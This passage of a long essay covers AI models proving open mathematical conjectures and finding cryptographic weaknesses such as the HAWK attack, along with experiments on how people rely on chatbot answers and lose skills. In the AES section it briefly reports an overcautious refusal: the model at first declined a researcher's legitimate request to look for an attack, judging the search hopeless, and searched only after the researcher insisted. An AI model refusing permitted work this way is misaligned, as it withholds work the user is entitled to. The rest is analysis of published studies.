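The influence of a switch is the change in the reading when someone flips it, squared and averaged over all settings of the switches. For x₄ that is 0.5², or 0.25. For x₃ it is 0.01. For x₁ and x₂ it is 0.02 each, because flipping one of them matters only when the other is on. The conjecture is that some switch always has an influence of at least a fixed power of v/d, however many switches there are, where v measures how much the reading varies and d is the polynomial's degree. An ordinary computer can therefore check the most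 influential switch, find the next one, and repeat until the remaining switches hardly affect the reading.

Mathematicians had proved many special cases of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, one as recently as August 2026. PSI's system, which ran a non-public Anthropic model, produced a complete proof on the third day of a run. The proof passed Lean's check, and the system later improved it twice. People at PSI had built the system and set it to work on the conjecture. Aaronson (2026) says in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he does not know how much PSI's software contributed compared with the model.

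The four researchers behind the August result have since read the full proof and written an exposition of it. They told PSI that the proof draws on and extends several lines of earlier work, and combines them in "a rather magical way". Aaronson thinks people would very likely have proved the conjecture given some more years. If he is right, the model did what able specialists would have done later, which still goes well beyond giving users access to what specialists have already done.

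### A weakness in HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check that a message or website is authentic. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for signatures that would withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular patterns of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in HAWK's lattice could attack the scheme, but they had not determined whether such a symmetry could be found efficiently.

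Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on the signature scheme HAWK that was not in any human text. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that recovering a key from a small version of HAWK takes 2³⁸ operations, about 67 million times fewer than the expected 2⁶⁴. Larger keys are still impractical to attack. But the designers would have to double the size of the keys to restore the intended security, and small keys were much of HAWK's appeal.

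Several copies of the model worked together for about 60 hours, at a cost of roughly $100,000. One copy rejected the main idea as infeasible, and another then made it work. The researcher in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave advice on things like how to keep track of ideas. The attack is a program, so anyone can run it and check whether it recovers the key. HAWK's designers confirmed the weakness, and The Hacker News (2026) reports that they withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published the attack.

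The same day, Anthropic also announced an attack on a weakened form of AES, a widely used cipher. This attack requires far more computation than anyone could perform. The model found it in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct.

At first the model had refused to look for it, replying that there was nothing easy to find in "the most-studied block cipher in existence". It could well have picked up that opinion from human writing. The researcher answered that the aim was to find something new and worth publishing. Human text can therefore make a model less likely to look for new results, and in this case the researcher, who had no new idea about the cipher, got the model to search by insisting.

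### Nine per cent

Companies chose to announce these three results, so they don't show how often such attempts fail. OpenAI's October release is more informative. OpenAI gave an internal model about 4,000 open problems, and on 6 October it published 722 papers with solutions or progress on 372 of them, roughly 9 per cent. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counts 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved, or about 6 per cent of the problems attempted. The company soon withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and repaired 14 others. At that point 42 per cent of the results had complete Lean proofs, but the three withdrawn manuscripts did not.

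Nine per cent is remarkable for problems that professional mathematicians had left open. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took only about as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro.

Ilse has only her thesis problem to solve. If it were typical of the 4,000, the model would have about a one in eleven chance of making progress on it. But that rate applies to one model and one amount of effort. Aaronson assumed that OpenAI had tried his conjecture, so he was surprised that it was missing from the October release. PSI announced a proof of it a month later.

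### Familiar methods and alien ones

Mathematicians' verdicts on the originality of these proofs vary widely. The 199-page paper in the October release rules out zeros of the zeta function in a region where nobody had managed to do so. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Under "originality", Leech and colleagues quote the verdict "nothing much", and the paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. But they also quote the mathematician Frank Calegari, who says that no one had imagined proving such a result without also proving the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture about where all the zeros lie. (An AI proof of the hypothesis itself followed in November.) Existing methods could evidently prove more than specialists had thought.

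The Unique Games Conjecture implies that many optimisation problems are hard even to solve approximately. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked for years on proving it, found the model's proof very strange. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes messages from Moshkovitz, his wife, saying that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and calling it "alien craziness". She suspected that a more natural proof might exist, and thought the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI. By contrast, experts who commented on the unit distance proof in May called its method "clever" and "elegant", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*.

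Critics who say the model only recombines known ideas can point to the zeta function and to the earlier work behind the Aaronson-Ambainis proof. The new code in the Unique Games proof fits that description much less well. The criticism is also weaker than it sounds, because mathematicians had access to the same ideas for years and did not combine them.

### The best attempt and the worst

The best models still make mistakes on questions that people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered between 96 and 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but averaged 86 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning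 helped far less with those questions than with text.

Without a check on the model's answers, the user needs nearly all of them to be right. Even a model with a 95 per cent chance of answering each question correctly has only about a 60 per cent chance of getting ten independent questions all right (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6).

Ilse can't check the chatbot's reply about her two medicines, and she will act on it. The proof that ω is 9/4 therefore gives her very little reason to trust what the chatbot tells her about drugs.

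### What survives of the repackaging objection

In 2025, defenders of the repackaging objection thought AI systems were very far from matching the human capacity to find truth. That is no longer true, at least in mathematics. Shalizi and Farrell, two of the most careful defenders, returned to the subject in October 2026 with *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*. They acknowledge that AI agents are solving major open problems in mathematics, to the discomfort of people who see models as parrots. They now compare AI to the songs of Homer, describing it as an epic that has grown to include a vast amount of practical knowledge and can act out its own story.

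Farrell (2026) introduces that essay in *Agentic AI is myth set in motion*. He says that AI is not an individual intelligence in the making, but that it does more than repeat what people have said. He calls it a kind of "condensate of human culture" that people can use in very novel ways. This description is better than the parrot, but only because it predicts less. If the novel ways include proving theorems that almost nobody expected, Ilse can no longer conclude from the description that a model will fail at something new. Farrell still denies that the model is an agent with aims of its own, but that is a separate question from whether it can solve her problem.

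The critics' best reply is that the proofs rest on human mathematics and human-built checkers. People defined ω, worked out why the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture mattered, and noticed that a symmetry would weaken HAWK. They also wrote Lean and chose the 4,000 problems. Without this work, the model would have had nothing to prove and no way to check its results. In *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, the mathematician Guillen (2026) argues from a similar view that mathematicians should take communal pride when a model produces an interesting new idea.

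All of that is true, but it applies to mathematicians as well. Aaronson and Ambainis relied on a 1998 theorem by Beals and four co-authors, which connects quantum algorithms to polynomials, and nobody credits Beals with the intelligence in their work. The checkers don't support the objection either, because checking a proof is different from finding one, and Lean could have checked a proof of the conjecture years ago if anyone had had one.

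So the claim that a model's answers only rearrange what people wrote is false in general, though it still describes much everyday use well, including Ilse's application letter. People also still choose most of the questions. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges his fellow mathematicians to decide what they want to happen to mathematics instead of asking, like spectators, what will happen to it. That is a sensible response to proofs becoming easy to produce, but these results don't show that only people could judge which problems are interesting.

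### A capable model and a more capable user

These systems can solve new problems on request, at least where something can check the result. They are therefore external intelligence as defined at the start, whether or not they understand anything. It doesn't follow that the user becomes more intelligent.

Engelbart wanted to improve the whole system of a person, her tools and her methods. By that measure the Anthropic researcher gained a great deal, and helped to find a weakness in HAWK that lattice experts had missed for two years. But Engelbart also wanted people to understand the problems they solved, and the gains in understanding were smaller. To validate the attack on AES, Anthropic's researchers spent several hundred hours learning cryptography and preparing the paper. Studying presumably made them better cryptographers, but the model's answer only gave them a reason to study.

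Even experts can have a proof without understanding it. The day after the October release, Aaronson wrote that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. A month later, he believed the proof of his own conjecture because Lean and human experts had checked it, but he did not yet understand it.

Campante (2026), in *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, asks what use knowledge is if people cannot understand it well enough to apply it. He suggests that experts who can work out what an AI has done may become more valuable. This seems right about methods, since people cannot adapt a technique they cannot follow. It is less convincing about results, since a standards body can reject HAWK once it knows that the attack works, and a mathematician can build on a theorem without reading its proof.

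How much a user gains also depends on what she already knows. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, the mathematician Idrissi (2026) describes using models to find references, write code and try to prove things. When one model gives him a promising argument, he asks two or three others to find flaws in it, then reads it critically himself. He does not treat their agreement as conclusive, because their errors are not independent. Someone without his training could do all of this except the critical reading.

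Suppose the model does find Ilse an arrangement with more points than any on record. Her short program confirms it, and her thesis now contains a result she would not have had otherwise. She may study the arrangement until she sees why it works, and learn some mathematics that way. If she doesn't, the program that confirmed the result won't help her answer an examiner who asks what would happen to the record under a slightly different rule.

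## How users decide whether to accept an answer

No program can confirm the chatbot's answer about Ilse's medicines, so she has to decide for herself whether to accept it. She chooses to ask the chatbot instead of a pharmacist, reads the reply, may check it, and may adopt it. How confident she is afterward affects what she does next. Psychologists can now measure most of these steps, but much of the checking happens where they can't observe it.

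### An assistant secretly set to be wrong

Shaw and Nave, who call AI a System 3 alongside intuition and deliberation, ran three experiments with a total of 1,372 participants and 9,593 trials. They preregistered all three, recording their predictions and planned analyses in advance. Participants solved seven puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem, in which a tempting wrong answer comes to mind first. Most participants had a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o beside each puzzle and could use it or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time.

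The 359 participants in Study 1 attempted puzzles in a laboratory. Those without a chatbot solved 45.8 per cent of the puzzles, while those with one solved 71.0 per cent when it was right and 31.5 per cent when it was wrong. These averages include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat (nearly half), so the effect on people who did consult it must have been larger.

Participants couldn't tell in advance whether the chatbot would be right, and they consulted it on 54.4 per cent of puzzles when it was right and 52.8 per cent when it was wrong. Once they had consulted it, they adopted its answer 92.7 per cent of the time when it was right and 79.8 per cent of the time when it was wrong. So they adopted its wrong answer on about 42 of every 100 puzzles with a faulty chatbot.

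The chatbot caused only some of those 42 mistakes, because it gave the same wrong answer that people tend to give unaided. People without a chatbot got 54 of every 100 puzzles wrong. With a faulty chatbot available, that rose to between 68 and 69, about 14 more. Shaw and Nave treat adopting a wrong answer as cognitive surrender, but they infer this from the answer and did not observe whether the person checked it. Someone who worked through a puzzle, made the usual mistake and then saw the same answer from the chatbot would count as having surrendered. By their measure, when people in the three studies consulted a faulty chatbot, they surrendered 73.2 per cent of the time. They rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7 per cent of the time, and otherwise rejected it but were still wrong.

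People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Their confidence did not drop significantly when they happened to get more of the faulty answers. In Study 3, where people rated their confidence after every puzzle, they were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. If Ilse feels sure about her medicines after reading the reply, her confidence is little evidence that the reply is correct.

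In Study 1, participants who said they trusted AI more were more likely to consult the chatbot and to adopt its mistakes. Participants who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence adopted fewer mistakes. People who enjoy effortful thinking also did better when the chatbot was wrong, partly because they consulted it less.

### Time pressure, money and feedback

Study 2 gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, time pressure reduced accuracy from 46.9 to 32.6 per cent. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those under pressure solved 71.3 per cent of the puzzles when it was right and 12.1 per cent when it was wrong. A hurried user therefore has more to gain from a good answer, but is less likely to work out the solution herself when the chatbot gives a bad one. Time pressure did not clearly make people more willing to adopt wrong answers.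 They adopted 72.3 per cent of them under pressure and 74.6 per cent without it. But when they rejected a wrong answer under pressure, they were less likely to find the right one themselves.

In Study 3, some participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0 per cent among people who got neither money nor feedback. They also adopted slightly more of its right answers, so they had not become suspicious of everything. But they still solved only 45.5 per cent of the puzzles when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent without it.

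Since Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, their experiment cannot show which of them helped. Two later papers separate them.

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether money changes how people use a model's advice. They asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, because a model trained mostly on text tends to get these wrong, and theirs was wrong almost every time. In one experiment, they varied only the payments. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and were reminded of this before every question. They asked for advice on 4.5 of the six questions and got 16 per cent right, compared with 5.3 questions and 11 per cent for the others. People who could not ask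 the model got 27 or 28 per cent right, with or without the payments. The payments made people a little more careful but did not reveal that the advice was bad.

### Learning that an assistant is unreliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student, on a question the student had been unsure about.

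The model's record affected how often it persuaded students only when they learned the correct answer after each conversation. With this feedback, the model persuaded 95 per cent of students in the fifth conversation if its four earlier answers had all been right, and 61 per cent if they had all been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90 and 89 per cent.

A further experiment made it much harder for the model to persuade students. The last question was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95 per cent on average, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. With feedback, it changed the minds of 67 per cent of the students it had previously helped and 21 per cent of those it had misled. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent and 48 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Other students saw only a line stating which answer the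 model gave. Across all the conditions, this line changed the minds of 17 per cent, whereas a conversation changed the minds of 42 per cent. Discussion made a false answer more convincing here, so being able to question a chatbot may not protect Ilse.

Students' trust in the model started high and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes, whereas Jones and colleagues had expected it to grow as the model proved reliable. Even without feedback, the students had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, the model persuaded 84 per cent of those it disagreed with when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. On questions they were unsure about, that gap disappeared. Ilse knows no pharmacology, and people seem to catch a model's errors mainly on subjects they already know something about.

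The models in these experiments were told to persuade people of falsehoods, so the results probably overstate how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead Ilse. But she gets no feedback on an ordinary chatbot's mistakes either. If it wrongly tells her that two medicines are safe together and she feels well for a month, she will take feeling well as confirmation.

The same paper bears on the objection by Ganapini and colleagues that surrender is just ordinary deference. In the last experiment, participants accepted a language model's position 83 per cent of the time and another person's 65 per cent of the time, so people evidently defer to human advisers too, though less often. The human advisers wrote their own arguments, so the gap may exist because the model's arguments were better, rather than because people place a special trust in machines. A fairer test would attribute identical arguments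 to a person in one group and to a model in the other.

Users may respond differently to advice about values than to answers about facts. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that people rated a model's advice about a donation more highly than a person's. But final donations did not differ between people advised by a model, people advised by a person, and people who got no advice.

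*Adjust for Trust* (2025) measured both under-reliance (rejecting good advice) and over-reliance (accepting bad advice) among people answering test questions with help from Meta's LLaMA-3.1. When trust was low, people rejected good advice 65 per cent of the time, and giving them reasons in favour of the model's answer reduced this to 44 per cent. When trust was high, giving them reasons against the answer reduced over-reliance from 56 to 42 per cent. The method requires measuring how much the user trusts the product, and both kinds of error remained common when it was used.

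### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

In Shaw and Nave's experiments, people could only be right or wrong. Outside a laboratory, they can also decline to answer, which is often wise when a mistake would be serious. Marcoccia and colleagues therefore let their 3,132 participants say that they didn't know.

In the first experiment, people without access to AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for those who could ask the model. A repeat of the experiment used prepared wrong answers so that technical failures could not affect the result, and the rates were 44 and 3 per cent. In an experiment that measured confidence, people with AI rated theirs at about 76 out of 100, although only 10 per cent of their answers were correct. People without AI rated theirs at about 30, and 28 per cent of their answers were correct.

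AI advice affected people even when they hadn't asked for it. In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically, as an AI summary does above search results. People who saw it declined to answer only 1 per cent of the time when no money was at stake, and 7 per cent of the time when a wrong answer cost them money. Without the advice, and with the same money at stake, they declined 39 per cent of the time.

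The researchers chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong, and some stronger models they checked often answered all but the hardest one correctly. The results therefore don't show that AI makes people less accurate in general, but they do show that an available answer can make people stop treating their own ignorance as a reason to hold back. Ilse had that reason before she opened the chatbot, and she would have gone to a pharmacist because of it.

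### How often the assistant has to be right

Shaw and Nave remark that cognitive surrender "is not inherently irrational", because deferring to a system with a better record can be the best choice. Their own results allow a rough calculation of how good that record must be. Suppose the chatbot is right with probability p, and that having access to it raises a user's accuracy by G points when it is right and lowers it by L points when it is wrong. Access pays on average if

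pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

In Study 1, G was about 25 and L about 15, so the break-even point is 15/40, or 37.5 per cent (36 per cent with unrounded figures). A chatbot that was wrong most of the time could still have helped these participants, because they were wrong more than half the time without it.

The break-even point depends on the user. In Study 3, it works out at about 31 per cent for people who got neither money nor feedback, and about 53 per cent for those who got both. The second group did much better alone, so they had less to gain from a right answer and more to lose from a wrong one. To benefit, a specialist asking about her own field needs a more accurate chatbot than a beginner does.

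The calculation assumes that people treat a chatbot the same way however reliable it is. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was right about half the time, and people might check a much more accurate one less often. In the extreme case, someone who always adopted the chatbot's answer would be right as often as it was, so she would gain only if it was more accurate than she was. For the average participant in Study 1, that means above 46 per cent. Participants did better than they would have by always adopting the answer, partly because they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones.

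It also assumes that a mistake the chatbot causes costs as much as a right answer it supplies is worth. If each mistake costs c times as much, the condition becomes

p > cL / (G + cL)

With the Study 1 figures, the break-even point rises to 55 per cent when c is 2, 75 per cent when c is 5, and 86 per cent when c is 10.

In this formula, the break-even point stays at 37.5 per cent however harmful wrong answers are, as long as they are equally harmful whoever gives them. The chatbot's right answers then prevent mistakes that are as harmful as the ones its wrong answers cause. The break-even point rises only if the chatbot's mistakes are worse than the ones it prevents, for instance because people act on them with more confidence.

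The harm a wrong answer would do matters more directly when the user could have left the question unanswered. Someone who would otherwise do nothing gains from adopting an answer only if p, the probability that the chatbot is right, is greater than c/(1 + c), where c is here the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one. The chatbot has to be right more than half the time when c is 1, and more than 91 per cent of the time when c is 10. Ilse should set a still higher standard, because she could ask a pharmacist, who is usually right. Even if the chatbot is much more likely than she is to be right about the two medicines, she may do better to ask the pharmacist.

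### Whether the pair beats the better partner

A user can do better with a model than without it and still do worse than the model alone. If Shaw and Nave's participants behaved the same way with a chatbot that was right 95 per cent of the time, they would solve about 69 per cent of the puzzles. That is far more than the 46 per cent they solved without a chatbot, but less than the 95 per cent they would solve by copying every answer.

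When a model is more accurate than its user, the two together can outperform the model alone only if the user knows when to overrule it. Suppose a model answers 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and the user overrules it on 12 of them. The user improves the result only if at least seven of those 12 are among the model's ten mistakes. A user who overrules it on 20 or more cannot improve the result.

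Before most people had used a language model, researchers had found that people usually decide badly whether to accept an AI's answer. In 2024 Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. According to the summary in *Confirmation bias* (2025), people working with AI did worse on average than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. They did worse on decisions but better on creating content. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI at the task, but typically did worse than the AI when the AI was better. The studies from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no clear effect in either direction. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* cautions that most of the experiments used simple systems from before today's language models.

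The successor to that meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), updates itself as new studies appear. It reports results as g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. Across 1,955 comparisons, people with AI did better than people without it (g = 0.53). But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The 2024 figure, −0.23, is within the new estimate's margin of error (−0.52 to −0.18), so this doesn't show that the problem is getting worse, though newer AI has evidently not removed it.

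The results in *AutoAnalysis* also vary so much between studies that the average is a poor guide to any one use. Fewer than a tenth of its comparisons included the AI alone, so most research that finds AI "helps" people cannot show whether the people helped too. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) makes this point about studies that only compare average performance with and without AI. A gain may be synergy, which comes from the joint work, or substitution, in which people just adopt the AI's answers. The paper proposes a statistical model of joint performance to distinguish the two.

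Professional training does not reliably teach people when to accept an AI's answer. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* (Zenil, Tegnér and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 140 radiologists in which AI help improved some readings of chest X-rays and made others worse. In another study it cites, experienced radiologists' accuracy in reading mammograms fell from 82 to 45.5 per cent when the AI's suggestions were wrong. Those systems analysed images, so the studies are only indirect evidence about chatbots. But the trial of GPT-4 with physicians, in which the model alone outscored the doctors who could use it, points to the same conclusion.

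This bears on whether a model enlarges its user's intelligence. On tasks where the model is better than the user, much of her improvement may be the model's own ability, minus what she loses by wrongly overruling it. She still gets better answers, but that is weak evidence that she and the model together are more capable than either alone.

### Machine, tool or companion

If people rely on language models badly, a better description of the models might help. There is little evidence for this, and most of it concerns what people believe or say rather than what they do.

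In *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) asked 410 American adults which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, then showed them advice labelled as ChatGPT's. The advice actually came from earlier participants and was right about 62 per cent of the time, roughly as often as the people receiving it. When the advice contradicted their answer, participants switched to it 58 per cent of the time, and they ended up no more accurate than before. Participants who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence, such as memory and reasoning, took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more feelings took it slightly less often.

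Colombatto and colleagues found that people who saw ChatGPT as conscious said they trusted it more but did not take more of its advice, so surveys of trust can be misleading about reliance. The results suggest that calling a model "intelligent" may be more likely to increase reliance than calling it "conscious". But the study measured beliefs that people already had, and people who take advice readily may also be more willing to call its source intelligent.

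In an experiment reported in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) showed participants a video of about five minutes that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, or showed them no video. The companion video made people credit models with more thoughts and feelings. Participants reported more trust after the tool video than after the companion video.

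In a follow-up, the researchers measured reliance by having 604 people answer factual questions with the help of prepared responses from a fictitious model called Theta. The videos had changed what people thought a model was, but participants agreed with Theta between 74 and 77 per cent of the time whichever video they had watched, and the small differences could easily be chance.

The one exception was responses from Theta that contained a contradiction, for example that divers could visit a sunken city and that diving there was banned. Everyone relied on these responses less, and people who had watched the machine video relied on them less still, agreeing 57 per cent of the time compared with 62 per cent overall. This effect is useful because the video made people warier of responses with a noticeable flaw without reducing their reliance on consistent ones.

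Human-like wording and design do not consistently make people prefer or trust a system. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) compared product descriptions with and without human terms and found that people were no more likely to prefer the human-like ones. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025) tested more and less human-like versions of a chatbot in several countries. Participants across these countries saw the more human-like version as more human, but a design that raised trust in one country could lower it in another.

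*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 2,000 conversations and found that a model's warmth, its competence and its apparent grasp of the user's point of view each predicted how much people trusted it. The effects were stronger for personal topics such as relationships than for factual ones. A warm manner might therefore affect Ilse's trust more if she asks whether to leave her boyfriend than if she asks about her medicines.

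None of these experiments tested whether calling a model an adviser, or a part of the user's own mind, has a different effect from calling it something else. The best direct evidence is Chen and colleagues' experiment, which measured the immediate effect of one short video on how people answered low-stakes questions. There, people's agreement with Theta depended much more on whether its response was consistent than on whether it was correct. Thinking of a chatbot as a machine may therefore help Ilse notice a wrong answer that contradicts itself, but it is unlikely to help if the wrong answer is consistent.

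## What users can do once the model is taken away

In most of the experiments on reliance, people could see the model's advice when they answered. But Ilse will have no chatbot when an examiner asks her to explain her record arrangement of points. She could also lose access if the company raises the price or its servers fail. Frankel (2025) reports in *AI may blunt our thinking skills* that Clark has this worry about online services, which a power cut or a cyberattack could make unavailable. People also need some skill of their own while the model is available, because someone has to notice when it is wrong.

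Losing a useful tool nearly always lowers performance, so a drop doesn't show that the tool has weakened its user's own skill. To check for that, researchers need to test users without the tool and compare their scores with the right baseline. For learners, this is the scores of similar people who practised without the tool, and scoring lower means that they missed some learning. People who already had the skill should be compared with their own earlier scores, since a decline means that they have lost some of it.

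### The abacus and the calculator

People who become expert with an abacus can eventually work without it by picturing the beads and moving them in their heads. In an essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, president of the Santa Fe Institute, calls such tools complementary cognitive artefacts, which leave their users more able than before. He contrasts them with competitive cognitive artefacts, such as mechanical calculators, satellite navigation and machine-learning systems. These also increase what people can do, but without them, he says, "we are no better than when we started".

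The Psychology of Technology Institute's *Cognitive Artifacts* gives a harsher version of his definition, in which competitive tools "leave us worse off without them". Its example is satellite navigation, which lets people's sense of direction atrophy. The two definitions describe different harms. A driver may never learn her way around a city, or she may start getting lost in one she used to know. Most experiments with chatbots can detect only missed learning, not the loss of an ability the user already had.

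In an essay for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, the philosopher John Danaher complains that Krakauer's definitions are not very precise. He traces the difference between the two kinds of tool to what each shows its user. A calculator multiplies 1,237 by 456 at once but hides the steps, so its user has nothing to rebuild in her head, whereas with an abacus she carries out the steps herself.

By this standard, a language model could be either sort of tool. Its inner workings are far harder to follow than a calculator's, but it can write out a long multiplication and explain each line. Ilse can ask for the answer or for the method, so the labels are better suited to ways of using a model than to the model itself.

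### Practising with the answers at hand

If so, the same model should have different effects depending on how it helps. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this in autumn 2023 with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*. They ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions. In each, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised on set problems and then took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem.

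During practice, some classes had only their notes and textbook, while others had one of two chatbots that ran on GPT-4. GPT Base was much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had hidden instructions that included the correct solutions and a direction to give hints without giving away the answer. The researchers assigned whole classes to each condition, and the school had already placed students in classes at random.

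During practice, students with only books scored about 28 out of 100. GPT Base raised scores by about 14 points and GPT Tutor by about 36. In the exam, students who had practised with only books scored 32. Those who had used GPT Base scored about 5 points (17 per cent) lower, and those who had used GPT Tutor did about as well as those who had used books. The chatbots narrowed the gap between weak and strong students during practice, but the gap returned in the exam.

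Bastani and colleagues conclude that GPT Base did this damage mainly because students used it as a crutch, rather than because it taught them its mistakes. It was often wrong, giving the right answer only 51 per cent of the time when the researchers simply asked for it. On practice problems where it tended to reason wrongly, its users' scores dropped sharply, but their scores on the matching exam problems hardly changed. A more accurate chatbot would not stop students from relying on it, and could make the problem worse by giving them less reason to do the work themselves.

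GPT Tutor prevented the harm. Its users more than doubled their practice scores but did no better in the exam than students who had practised with a textbook.

Adults can show a similar effect within 15 minutes. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave some participants GPT-5 in a sidebar. They then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems. In the first experiment, people who had used the assistant solved 57 per cent of these, compared with 74 per cent for those who had worked without it.

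Part of that gap probably came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. Weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers, so the researchers removed 43 of the 163 people without AI but 6 of the 191 with it. In a second experiment they screened people with an unaided test beforehand, and the figures were closer, at 71 and 77 per cent. In a third experiment, which used reading questions from practice material for a US college-entrance test, the figures were 76 and 89 per cent.

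Participants could also skip a problem without penalty, which Liu and colleagues treat as giving up. People who had lost the assistant skipped 8 per cent of the reading questions, and the others skipped 1 per cent. In the second fractions experiment the figures were 10 and 7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change how long people expect a problem to take, so working alone feels harder.

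People don't forget how to do fractions in 15 minutes, so missed practice and less willingness to work on the problems are more plausible causes than lost skill. Participants earned the same however many problems they solved, and some may have resented losing the help. Liu and colleagues tested them immediately afterwards, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day.

### Six ways to use an assistant

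Professionals often have to learn something new while getting a job done. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library for running several operations at once that none of them had used. Half had an assistant running GPT-4o, which could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. (Tamkin works at Anthropic, which sells coding assistants, and Shen did the research in its fellows programme.)

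The programmers with AI scored 4.15 points lower on average, out of 27. They were not significantly faster, but all of them finished both tasks, while four of the 26 without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they supervise code written by a model. Programmers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them alone, which is probably how they learned to find them.

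Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI users and sorted them by how they had worked:

| What the programmer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the assistant fix or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
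| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

Programmers who asked the model only about concepts took two and a half minutes longer than those who delegated everything to it, and scored 26 percentage points higher. But the groups were tiny, and the highest group average comes from two people. The programmers also chose how to work, and curious ones may learn more whatever tool they have.

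The second experiment by Liu and colleagues had larger groups, but participants again chose how to use the assistant. The 189 people who said they had mainly used it to get answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems. The 82 who had used it for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had it. All these groups had done about equally well on a test beforehand, though it contained only three easy problems. In Turkey, the researchers decided which classes got hints, and hints still prevented the harm. This makes it more likely that how people use a model affects what they learn, and doesn't just reflect who learns better.

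People who choose a better way to use a model may not stick to it. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the programmers told to work without AI used it anyway. In another, with stricter warnings, about 25 per cent still did. This is discouraging for Ilse if she plans to keep her skills by asking the chatbot only for hints.

### Doctors who already had the skill

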